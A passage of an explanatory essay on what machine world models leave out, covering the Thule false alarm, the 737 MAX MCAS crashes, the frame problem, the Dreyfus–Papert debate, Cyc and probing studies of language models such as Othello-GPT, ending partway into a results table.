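# What machines miss when they model the world, and what that means for designing autonomous systems

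## What does it mean for a machine to model the world?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, driverless cars, and software agents that edit code or book travel, though they differ enormously in what they can do. Each works from a model, which engineers also call a world model. This is a partial description of the machine's surroundings that it uses to predict what will happen or to select what to do. The people around the machine bring much broader knowledge to the same situation, and many of the hard problems in designing autonomous systems come from this difference in knowledge.

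A household thermostat has a very simple model of the world. It represents the air temperature at its sensor and a target, say 20 degrees, and runs the heating when the reading falls below the target. Because it represents nothing else about the house, it keeps heating while warmth escapes through an open window, warms empty rooms when the family is away, and leaves the family cold if a lamp heats the sensor.

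The device is intact in each of these cases, but the source of the error differs. The lamp distorts the machine's inputs, the measurements that reach it from outside. The open window is missing from its model. The empty house shows a weakness in its objective, the result its designers or owners set it to achieve. Keeping the house at 20 degrees at all hours is a poor statement of what an absent family wants. A situation lies outside the model when the model omits or misrepresents the situation's important features.

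Engineers wrote the thermostat's model by hand, and anyone with the wiring diagram can list what it contains. Other systems learn their models from data: a designer supplies many recorded examples and a procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers until its predictions fit them. After months of use, a learning thermostat might pick up that the family leaves at eight on weekdays and start turning the heating down then. It will also turn the heating down at eight on a public holiday, when the family is at home. Learning lets a machine capture regularities that nobody thought to write down, but nobody has a list of what it captured, so people have to find the omissions by testing. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn their models of the world from vast amounts of text, and how much of the world those models capture is disputed.

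### Smith's argument about proof

In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that program verification, the mathematical proof that a program is correct, could not give the assurance people wanted from it. Many computer scientists in the 1970s and 1980s hoped that such proofs could close the gap between model and world.

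Smith opens with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith took the story from a book by Edmund Berkeley that relied on newspaper and wire reports of December 1960, so its details deserve some caution, but his argument depends only on the outline.

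A programmer works with a specification, which states what the system should achieve, and a program, which gives the steps for achieving it. In Smith's example of a milk round, the specification might require one delivery to each store over the shortest total distance, and the program would give the route street by street. A proof of correctness shows that any machine following the program will satisfy the specification. Because the proof compares one formal text with another, Smith wanted his colleagues to call the result "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness."

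Specifications can also fail to capture what their writers want. Suppose a programmer wants to split a number C into two factors, and the specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C satisfies it, so given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14.

Such repairs are easy in arithmetic but not for a refrigerator. Smith imagines a contract with an outside supplier that sets the refrigerator's interior temperature (3 to 6 degrees), power consumption, cost and volume. The buyer also assumes, without saying so, that the product won't be a cold plastic bag, weigh more than a ton or fire projectiles when the door opens. And a working refrigerator will violate the temperature clause if a customer runs a toaster inside it. People who read a contract supply the missing conditions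 from common sense, but a program has no reader to do this.

A program and its specification are both written in terms of a model, and the model leaves things out. In Smith's day, traffic-light controllers represented traffic by the metal in a vehicle and the time a vehicle takes to cross. Bicycles contained too little iron to trigger the detectors, and Smith once saw the cross-light turn green while a tractor was still halfway over the junction. He doesn't blame carelessness, because every model has to ignore things to be of any use. A model that omitted nothing would be as unmanageable as the world. But a system's actions also affect what its model leaves out. A drug pump computes with a few numbers about a patient, then puts a real drug into the whole body, including everything the numbers omit.

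The proof connects the program to the specification, and both depend on the model, but the machine acts on the world. Model theory, a branch of logic, studies how descriptions and programs correspond to a model, but Smith says no theory covers how the model corresponds to the world. Even if someone had written a formal specification for the Thule system and proved the software correct, there is no reason to think they would have considered the moon, because the specification would have described radar returns in the terms of the same model. Simulation has the same limit, since programmers build the simulated world from the model too. The remaining option is to try the system in the real setting, where it has room to fail, and Smith points out that nobody can do that with a nuclear defence system.

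Peter Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification*, accepted much of the worry but denied that the argument applies to all programs. He thinks Smith conflates two kinds of model. One is a facsimile, such as a tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel, which is a separate object that resembles the original in some respects and differs in others. The other is a description, which can leave things out without distorting anything. "My jacket is red" is true even though it omits the jacket's size and pockets. Some programs need only descriptions. For example, a program that finds the greatest common divisor of small whole numbers deals only with mathematics, and a proof can cover everything about it except hardware failure.

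Ladkin also borrows an objection that Bishop Berkeley raised against John Locke's theory of perception. If people perceived only their ideas of things, they could never find out whether the ideas resembled the things. Similarly, engineers who had access to the world only through facsimiles could never tell a good facsimile from a bad one. Since they can tell, they must have some direct access to what they are modelling, and may sometimes be able to describe it directly in the specification.

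This refutes the claim that verification can never show that a system does what people intend, but most of the problems that matter for machines acting in the physical world remain. Ladkin calls requirements the logical weak point, and he includes the drug pump and the missile-warning system among the cases where it may be impossible to establish precisely that the system matches its users' intentions. The argument from Berkeley is also about engineers. People can compare a model with the world, but the machine they build may not be able to do so while it is running.

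### Literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned about literal-minded machines in 1950. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods take up his warning in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, 2024). They define a literal-minded machine as a system that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Such a machine does what would be appropriate if its model were accurate. The thermostat is always literal-minded, but this usually does no harm because the window is shut. Harm occurs only when the model doesn't match the world, and it grows with the power people have given the machine to act on its own.

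Woods had earlier turned Wiener's warning into a comparison between machines and people. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002), a short paper that condenses field studies of people working with computers, calls this comparison "Norbert's contrast". It describes machines as literal-minded and cut off from their surroundings, whereas people respond to context and care how things turn out because the result affects them.

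The contrast combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is about context, or what an agent can take into account. The people assessing the Thule alarm used Khrushchev's travel plans to judge a radar signal, though presumably no one had listed those plans as relevant to radar. Better sensors and richer models could narrow this difference between people and machines, and in some settings might remove it. The second is about stakes, or what the outcome means for the agent. If the people at that meeting had judged wrongly, they could have lost their lives and their families. The warning computer had nothing to lose, and more data would not have changed that. Whether having a stake is a reason to keep people in charge is a separate question, and partly a moral one.

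Woods draws the contrast from earlier work and does not test it. The Thule story cannot separate the claims either, because the people there had both context and a stake. He also describes the contrast as a tendency, in which people and computers start from opposite points and fall back to them unless someone keeps investing effort. So machines could respond to context with continued effort, and people could presumably behave literally when they are tired or hurried.

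Smith would agree that human models are partial too. He thought that giving a person a few seconds to decide on a nuclear launch should worry us for much the same reasons as giving the decision to a computer. But societies expect people, unlike computers, to use judgement when their instructions don't fit the case, to the point that a soldier who murders civilians under strict orders can face a court martial.

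### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes killed 346 people in total, and on both aircraft flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people aboard died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that all 157 people aboard died.

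The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The official Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), explains why Boeing added it. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the airflow. Certification rules do not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, the condition in which the wings lose lift. MCAS corrected the handling and kept the MAX similar enough to the older 737 that pilots could switch without simulator training.

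MCAS modeled the flight with a handful of variables: whether the aircraft was in the air, the flap position, the pitch rate, the airspeed, the Mach number and the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only the one on the side of whichever flight computer was in command for that flight. Its model did not include the possibility that this sensor was wrong. With the autopilot off and the flaps up, a high reading caused MCAS to tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the movable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

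On flight 610, MCAS wrongly represented the aircraft as having its nose far too high. The left sensor, which an engineer had fitted the day before, read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. The cockpit instruments showed a roughly level aircraft at a fairly high speed. Lowering the nose would have been the right thing to do if MCAS's representation had been correct.

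Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had first set the limit at 0.6 degrees but raised it after flight tests at low speeds. The stabilizer had only 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel, so two uncorrected activations could use it up. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS could start again five seconds later if the reading was still high. Its designers had assumed that crews would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance. The software therefore treated the pilots' resistance only as a signal to reset, even though it was good evidence that something was wrong.

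The crew could feel the control column growing heavy and see the aircraft losing height. The stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, ran continuously after lift-off and may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning. The crew also had to deal with messages that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. They did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had left it out of the manual and the training.

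They also could not see that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The certified design included an alert for this, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Lion Air was not among the roughly one-fifth of airlines that had bought the indicator. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, several months after deliveries began, according to KNKT, or in 2015, according to Dekker and Woods.

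KNKT lists three ways the crew could have stopped it, had they recognised the problem: they could have left the electric trim switches alone, which would have avoided resetting MCAS; held the switches long enough to restore full balance; or cut the power to the trim motor and turned the trim wheel by hand. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew faced the same fault and cut the power after 12 activations and 3 minutes 40 seconds. An off-duty pilot in the observer's seat had warned them that the aircraft was diving. Their captain left both the stick shaker and the runaway trim out of the maintenance log, so the next crew could not have learned of either from it. On flight 610, the captain kept control for a time by trimming against MCAS, but he did not explain this when he handed over to the first officer. The first officer trimmed too little, and the force needed on the column rose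 past 100 pounds, above the 75 that regulations allow.

Dekker and Woods write that MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than pilots could counter with the electric switches. This seems to conflict with the official report, in which the switches can override MCAS at any time and the captain uses them successfully. The obstacle for the Lion Air crew was recognizing the problem.

When the Ethiopian crew flew, Boeing had already issued a bulletin directing pilots to the cutout procedure. The Ethiopian investigators' final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, caused by a false angle-of-attack reading. According to Dekker and Woods, the pilots could not turn the hand wheel that the procedure relied on, because the air loads on the tail were too great at the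 speed of the dive. Switching the electric trim back on also reactivated MCAS. How much the crew's handling contributed is still disputed. The American accident investigators, NTSB (2023), criticized the Ethiopian report for paying too little attention to human performance.

A simpler reading is that Boeing let a powerful control depend on a single sensor, and that models of the world have little to do with it. KNKT found that MCAS "was not a fail-safe design" and had no redundancy. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) quotes Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, as saying the Indonesian findings confirmed that Boeing failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA failed to catch the problem. On this view, the remedy is the standard engineering practice of fitting two sensors and comparing them.

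The certification record supports that reading up to a point. Boeing had graded an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" failure, for which a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 was acceptable. The next grade, "hazardous", requires a probability of less than 1 in 10 million, which generally means using two sensors. KNKT estimated the sensor failure rate on the MAX at about 1 in a million hours, based on one failure in some 500,000 fleet hours with two sensors per aircraft. That rate is acceptable for a "major" failure but too high for a "hazardous" one. An estimate from a single event is unreliable, though, and the longer record of the 737 family (25 stick-shaker activations, mostly due to these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours) gives a rate of about 1 in 10 million, roughly at the "hazardous" limit. The grade mattered more than the exact rate because a "hazardous" rating would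 also have required detailed failure analyses, which look for any single part that could make the whole function fail.

The grade came from a model too, a model of pilots. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that crews would respond within three seconds and then trim away the extra force. Its simulator tests covered a movement of 0.6 degrees but not the full 2.5, and they did not include repeated activations. Ladkin had proposed that engineers handle human operators with a conditional: if the operator behaves as specified, the system behaves as specified. He conceded that guaranteeing the "if" may be trickier. Boeing's analysis had this form, and its condition was not met. Both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column within two or three seconds but did not consistently follow up with trim.

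Dekker and Woods answer the redundancy reading by pointing to other industries. Drug-infusion devices and stock-trading software have no angle-of-attack sensors, yet they have misbehaved in the same way, for instance because of hidden dependencies in their code. Dekker and Woods argue that all these cases involve automation that has a great deal of authority but gives people little sign of what it is doing and few good ways to redirect it. Fixing the trigger after each accident leaves that arrangement in place. They also object that engineers counted only the control software as "the system" and left out sensors, alerts and pilots' controls, which allowed many people to claim that the automation had not failed. They add that analysts who find an escape route afterwards have time and knowledge that the crew lacked.

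A second sensor would very probably have prevented both crashes, because comparing the two readings would have exposed the false one before MCAS acted on it. At Thule, a second radar would have received the same echo from the moon and confirmed the alarm. Redundancy can deal with false inputs, but it can't add a feature the model never had. The MAX is therefore a less pure case of literal-mindedness than Dekker and Woods make it, since ordinary engineering could have fixed the immediate cause. Their account is stronger on why nobody made that fix, and on why a fault that one crew survived, with 12 activations and an extra pilot in the cockpit, killed everyone on the aircraft's next flight.

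## What do people know that is hard to put into a machine?

Most of what MCAS's model lacked was ordinary knowledge. Any adult knows, for example, that a pilot who repeatedly pulls back on the controls probably has a reason. Such knowledge comes in at least four kinds, and machines lack them for different reasons.

The most basic knowledge that is hard to put into a machine is of everyday physics and cause. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett lists some of what he has to know to get himself a turkey sandwich and a beer. Friction will keep the turkey between the slices of bread while he carries the plate. Beer that is in the glass is no longer in the bottle. A hand that is holding the mayonnaise jar can't also spread the mayonnaise. Philosophers overlooked these facts because nobody thinks about them while making a sandwich, but AI researchers had to notice them because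 a computer starts out with no knowledge.

People also know social rules and can often guess what other people intend or how they will behave. In *What Computers Can't Do*, an attack on the AI research of the time, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) gives the example of betting on horses. The racing form lists the horse's age, jockey and past results. But a bettor who reads in the obituaries that the jockey's mother died yesterday may bet against the form, because people often perform worse after a death in the family. The bettor would also know that it would be inappropriate to ask the jockey for a tip that day.

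People who know what a task is for can tell when to break its rules. A driver who finds a fallen tree in the lane will cross the solid line to get round it if the road ahead is clear, since the line is there to prevent collisions. A machine that has the rule but doesn't know its purpose will wait behind the tree. Dreyfus quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that traffic regulations permit and forbid certain actions but don't prescribe every movement, and that nobody would know what a complete set would look like.

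The economist Friedrich Hayek described local knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central economic planning. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and so needs to know which ship is leaving this week with room in its hold. Hayek argued that statistics can't give a planning office such facts, because statisticians produce totals by lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. A newcomer to the port lacks this knowledge just as a machine does, no matter how much either has studied. Local knowledge is one reason a person on the spot may want to override a machine.

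People can't always state what they know, even when they use it every day. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he had worked out how cyclists stay upright. They steer towards the side they are falling to, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of their curve is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it won't teach anyone to ride.

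### The frame problem and the qualification problem

Even facts that people can state are hard to give to a machine in a form it can use. Dennett explains the difficulty with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, works out that the battery is on a wagon, and plans an action, PULLOUT (Wagon, Room, t), to remove the wagon from the room. R1 gets the battery out in time, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

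The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before it acts. R1D1 proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes just after it starts proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The designers teach their next robot, R2D1, to label each implication as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room, and the designers shout at it to do something. It answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, listing each one once it has found it irrelevant, and then the bomb goes off.

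R2D1's mistake is to examine everything to decide what to ignore, which takes as long as considering it all. A person fetching the battery would never think about the colour of the walls. Dennett calls this the frame problem, though he admits he is using the name more broadly than its inventors did.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term "frame problem" in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted to describe actions in formal logic, where a program can conclude only what its statements imply. If a program is given only the statement that painting a box makes it red, it can't conclude that the box is still where it was. Somebody has to add that painting doesn't change the box's location or its weight, and do the same for every other action and every fact that the action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts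 that could change, that could mean nearly 100,000 extra statements.

The obvious fix is a general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them, but this is awkward to write in logic. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed why in the mid-1980s with the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The rule should imply that he dies. But it also allows a history in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the man lives, because each history contains one exception to the rule. Logicians found solutions, including a set of axioms about causes by Vladimir Lifschitz, which McCarthy put in an appendix to a draft of *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). These solutions work where somebody has already listed the actions and the facts, but they don't give a robot a way to decide which consequences are worth considering in the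 time it has to act.

McCarthy called a related difficulty the "qualification problem", which is the problem of listing everything that must be true for an action to work. His example in *Circumscription* (1980) is crossing a river by rowing boat. The boat must have oars and rowlocks, they must be unbroken and fit each other, the boat mustn't leak, and the list can always be extended. Smith's refrigerator buyer, who never specified that the product shouldn't fire projectiles, had the same trouble. McCarthy proposed letting the program assume that there are no obstacles except the ones its information implies. The program can then act, but it takes its information literally by design and assumes that the boat doesn't leak if nobody has mentioned a leak.

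### Dreyfus and Papert

Dreyfus thought that better logic would not help, because human understanding does not consist of facts and rules. He argued that facts are relevant only in relation to some purpose. The weight of a chess piece never matters to the players but may matter to the manufacturer. A computer with no purposes of its own must therefore treat every fact as possibly relevant. It will never finish predicting the result of a race if it checks them all, and it will sometimes miss the deciding fact if its programmers exclude some in advance.

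No single rule can pick out the relevant facts for a machine, because the right rule depends on the context. A knife means something different in a kitchen, an operating theatre and a fight. To recognise the kitchen, the machine needs more rules about which features of the room matter, and those rules depend on a wider context. Dreyfus concluded that the programmer could stop this regress only by writing down everything people take for granted in being human.

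On his account, people avoid the regress because they have a body, a situation and needs. A learner driver follows rules slowly and consciously until the body takes over. The rules may then play no part in producing the movement, though a scientist could still use rules to describe it. A person among thugs sees a bulge in a pocket as menacing without searching a list of facts about pockets. Needs make some things stand out, but they are too indefinite to enter as a list of goals. A man who falls in love discovers only then that he needed this particular woman, so nobody could have written that goal down beforehand.

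Papert (1968) had already answered an earlier version of this argument in a furious memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Seymour Papert was an AI researcher at MIT, where Dreyfus also taught. He accused Dreyfus of the "superhuman human fallacy", comparing machines with a person who never overlooks anything. Dreyfus had complained that a machine might miss the jockey's quarrel with the owner that morning, but most people at the track would miss it too.

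Papert also objects that Dreyfus treats his own failure to think of a method as proof that none exists. Dreyfus had argued that a computer can't interpret an ambiguous sentence, because the meaning of each word depends on the others and the machine would go round in a circle. Papert answers with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither number can be settled before the other, but anyone who has done school algebra can find both. Papert also answers the objection that a machine would take too long to search an enormous list. A telephone directory is such a list, and its alphabetical order lets people find a name without reading the whole book. Dreyfus had also written that no program could play even amateur chess, so Papert arranged a game between him and a program by Richard Greenblatt, which Dreyfus lost.

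Dreyfus's 1972 version of the racing example is more careful. He concedes that human bettors are no more omniscient than machines, and claims only that they can see the relevance of an odd fact when they come across it. Papert's telephone directory doesn't answer this claim, because alphabetical order helps someone who already knows which name to look up, and nobody would think to file the effects of grief under horse racing.

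Papert theorized that intelligence comes from having a great deal of knowledge and ways of operating on it. The early programs had almost no knowledge. He asked whether a program failed because it was a computer or "because it is an ignorant computer."

### Trying to write it all down

Cyc was the largest attempt to supply this knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later ran it through a company, Cycorp. His staff wrote everyday knowledge into a formal language, one statement at a time, concentrating on what an encyclopedia leaves out because its readers already know it. In one of Lenat's examples, a user searches for a picture of a happy person, and Cyc finds a photograph whose caption describes a man watching his daughter learn to walk. The caption doesn't mention happiness, but Cyc infers it from stored statements about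 parents, children and what pleases people.

Lenat estimated early on that Cyc would take about 350 person-years of work, and he hoped that by the mid-1990s it would know enough to learn the rest by reading. By the late 2010s the team had put in over 1,000 person-years and written more than 20 million statements. Cyc had some specialised uses. At the Cleveland Clinic, for instance, it helped medical researchers turn questions in English into database searches. But it still could not pick up general knowledge by reading, and Cycorp had published few tests that outsiders could use to judge how much common sense it had.

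This was a poor result for the effort, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Papert and Dreyfus, because a supporter could always say that Cyc needed more statements. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987), a Yale computer scientist, made a similar complaint about the whole logic-based programme, which he had once supported. His target was Hayes's 1978 proposal, in *Naive Physics Manifesto*, for an all-out effort to write commonsense knowledge in formal logic. Hayes thought researchers could do this without worrying about the programs that would eventually use the knowledge.

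McDermott thought the slow progress since then was "no accident". Logic covers deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but very few interesting inferences are deductive. A mechanic who hears a click when the driver turns the key concludes that the battery is flat. This is sensible, but the click could have another cause, and no list of true statements about cars would make the conclusion certain. If most thinking works like this, writing down a large set of logical statements reveals little about what a machine could do with them. There is also no way to tell when the set is complete.

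McDermott disliked the conclusion because he feared that the alternative to logic was just programming, with no theory behind it. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and wants somebody to find a flaw in the reasoning. They thought he hadn't gone far enough. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, also largely agreed with McDermott. McCarthy (1986) disagreed in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, granting that nobody had yet written down what people know but still calling logic "the only game in town".

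In a remark quoted from *Out of Their Minds*, McCarthy attributes the slow progress to people's difficulty in formulating many facts about their own thinking that are obvious once someone suggests them. Anybody will agree that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, but nobody would think to write it down. If he is right, people asked to list what they know will always leave things out without noticing.

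### What learning changes

Systems that learn from data don't depend on such a list. Dreyfus limited his 1972 argument to programs that receive an adult's intelligence fully formed, and said the science of the time could not settle whether a computer could learn like a child. He returned to the question with his brother Stuart, an engineer, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, written in the late 1980s, when neural networks were coming back into fashion. These are programs in which many simple units adjust the strength of their connections as they work through examples. The brothers welcomed them as a sign that intelligent behaviour might not need a theory of the world. A child who plays with water and sand for years may gain a sense of what typical liquids and solids do without ever learning any rules of physics.

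The regress of rules and the endless list of facts were both arguments against hand-written programs. They have little force against a trained network, which does not look facts up one by one. A current chatbot asked whether to back a jockey whose mother died yesterday will raise the subject of grief, though nobody programmed a link between grief and betting. The chatbot runs on digital computers and has no body, so its answer is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's stronger claim that a digital machine without a body could not pick out what matters in a situation. Dreyfus also wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a versatile machine that would type out what people say to it, and that further progress was unlikely, but phones now do this.

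A defender of the original claim could reply that language models learn from text written by people with bodies and needs, and that the models got their sense of relevance from those people and could never have developed it alone. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than the original. Good answers in conversation also don't prove that a system has a sound model of the physical world, so that needs to be tested.

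Dreyfus and Dreyfus's argument about generalisation has lasted better. They point out that any set of examples fits more than one pattern. When a network gives an unexpected answer, its designers say that it has failed to generalise, but it may have been following a different pattern that matched theirs on every earlier example. The learning thermostat turned the heating down on a public holiday because it had learned to do so at eight on weekdays, while the family wanted the heating turned down when they went out. The brothers suggest that a network might not generalise as people do without human needs, emotions and a body that can be injured. Their premise holds for any system that learns, but their conclusion is less certain, because a larger and more varied set of examples can also rule out wrong patterns. A few years of data that included holidays would have helped the thermostat, but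 the difficulty would remain for cases that the data never covered.

Learning supplies little local knowledge. When Dreyfus said that people are in a situation and computers are not, he conflated two things. One is the ability to see that a quarrel with a horse's owner matters to a bet, and machines seem to learn much of that from text. The other is being at the stables this morning to hear the quarrel. Training on older data can't provide this, so someone has to tell the machine or give it a way to find out. The problem is access more than intelligence, since a brilliant human bettor on another continent wouldn't know about the quarrel either.

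### What people get wrong

Any comparison of this kind can overestimate people, as with Papert's superhuman human, because they understand physics and machinery less well than they think. In *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces* (1980), Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed undergraduates drawings of curved metal tubes lying flat and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it shot out of the end. The ball goes straight because nothing is pushing it sideways any more. For a tube coiled into a spiral, about half the students drew a path that kept curving. Some students who made such mistakes had taken physics courses.

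McCloskey's *Intuitive Physics* (1983) describes a similar test with a metal ball that falls from an aircraft in level flight. The ball keeps the aircraft's forward speed, so it follows a forward arc. Only 40% of the students drew this arc. Another 36% drew the ball falling straight down, and the rest drew it falling along a slanting line or backwards. People also make this mistake when they act. When McCloskey's team asked students to drop a ball onto a target while walking across a room, about half let go directly above the target, and the ball landed beyond it.

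People reason better about physics when the problem is familiar. In *Intuitive Reasoning about Abstract and Familiar Physics Problems* (1986), Mary Kaiser, John Jonides and Joanne Alexander found that students who got the curved tube wrong were more likely to be right about water coming out of a curled hose, although the physics is the same. This fits the Dreyfus brothers' picture of the child with water and sand. People's intuitive knowledge of physics may be largely a stock of typical cases, reliable near those cases and unreliable away from them. If so, people share this weakness with machines that learn.

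People also overrate how well they understand mechanisms. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil first asked 16 Yale graduate students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 everyday devices and systems. The students then explained in writing, step by step, how a few of them worked, such as a cylinder lock or a helicopter, and re-rated their original understanding. They rated it again after answering a question that tested the explanation, such as how someone could pick the lock. The ratings fell both times. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth and found it again in larger groups of undergraduates.

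The illusion is narrower than general overconfidence. In further studies, people overestimated their knowledge of capital cities much less, and they hardly overestimated their knowledge of procedures such as baking cookies. The illusion was strongest for devices with many visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they could work out with the object in front of them for what they already know. If engineers and their expert advisers do the same, they may feel sure they can describe a device completely and find the gaps only when they write the description out or when a machine acts on it.

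## How good are today's AI systems' models of the world?

Engineers start training the networks behind today's chatbots by having them read part of a text and guess the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each guess, training adjusts the network to make the right token slightly more probable next time. This task is much simpler than modeling the world, and nobody wrote a model of the world into the networks.

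This task can reward a network for modelling the world. Suppose that in a story Anna puts her keys in a red box, her brother carries the box up to the attic, and a page later Anna goes to fetch her keys. A network that has kept track of the keys can predict "attic" much more easily. But training favours anything that lowers the error, including shortcuts. People in stories often leave keys in kitchens and coat pockets, and a network can guess many words correctly from such associations without tracking any particular set of keys, so we can't tell from a correct guess alone which method it used.

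Researchers can test a network's model of the world in two ways. They can look inside the network for numbers that correspond to the state of the world, such as where the keys are, or they can look only at its answers and check whether they are all consistent with a single world. Both methods require knowing the true state of the world exactly, which is why so much of the evidence comes from board games, street maps and simulated planets.

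### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known early evidence came from Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board. Placing a disc flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so one move can change many squares, and the legal moves depend on the whole position. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network called Othello-GPT on written records of games in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The records represented each of the 60 playable squares as a symbol, and the network received no rules or picture of the board. In one set of records, a computer had picked every move at random from the legal ones, so there was no strategy to imitate.

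The network learned to predict legal moves almost every time. To find out how, the team used probes, which are small programs trained separately to read one fact from a network's internal numbers, such as whether a certain square is black, white or empty. The probes recovered the board with few errors. The team then changed the internal numbers so that a probe would read a different board, and the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. The probes alone could show only that the information was present, not that the network used it.

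A probe can also miss information that a model has. In a model trained on Othello, the simplest kind of probe did badly at telling black discs from white. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that it did well at telling the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. The model did represent the board, but relative to the player about to move rather than by colour. Yuan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board, with accuracy of up to 99%.

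A network trained to predict the next item can therefore learn a model of a world it never sees. Othello is an easy case, though, because the board has 64 squares, the rules never change, and a computer can generate as many games as needed.

### Two routes to the same corner

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the obvious test of a network's behaviour, whether its next move is legal, can be very weak. The paper's example is a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

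Their own tests compare longer continuations. Take a district with eight corners, in which every line is a two-way street:

```
A --- B --- C --- D
|     |     |     |
E --- F --- G --- H
```

A driver who starts at A can reach F by going east then south, or south then east. The driver has the same options from F either way, so a network that allows "east, north" after the first route but forbids it after the second is treating one corner as two. Vafa and colleagues call this a failure of compression.

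Routes to different corners must differ in some continuation, but the difference may not appear in the next move. B and C both allow a turn west, east or south, so checking only the next turn can't tell them apart. But a driver can go east twice from B, whereas a second move east from C would leave the map. A network that allows the same continuations from both corners fails the distinction test. The tests rest on a theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode, which guarantees that in a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules, any two different states can be told apart by some sequence of moves.

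To test this on a real map, the team trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between the pick-up and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic, and a third from routes that wandered at random. The table gives their scores, and the true map would score 1.00 in every column. The distinction column shows the share of true differences between intersections that the network picked up. The last column shows how often the network still produced a valid route when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with other legal turns.

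| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current corner | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
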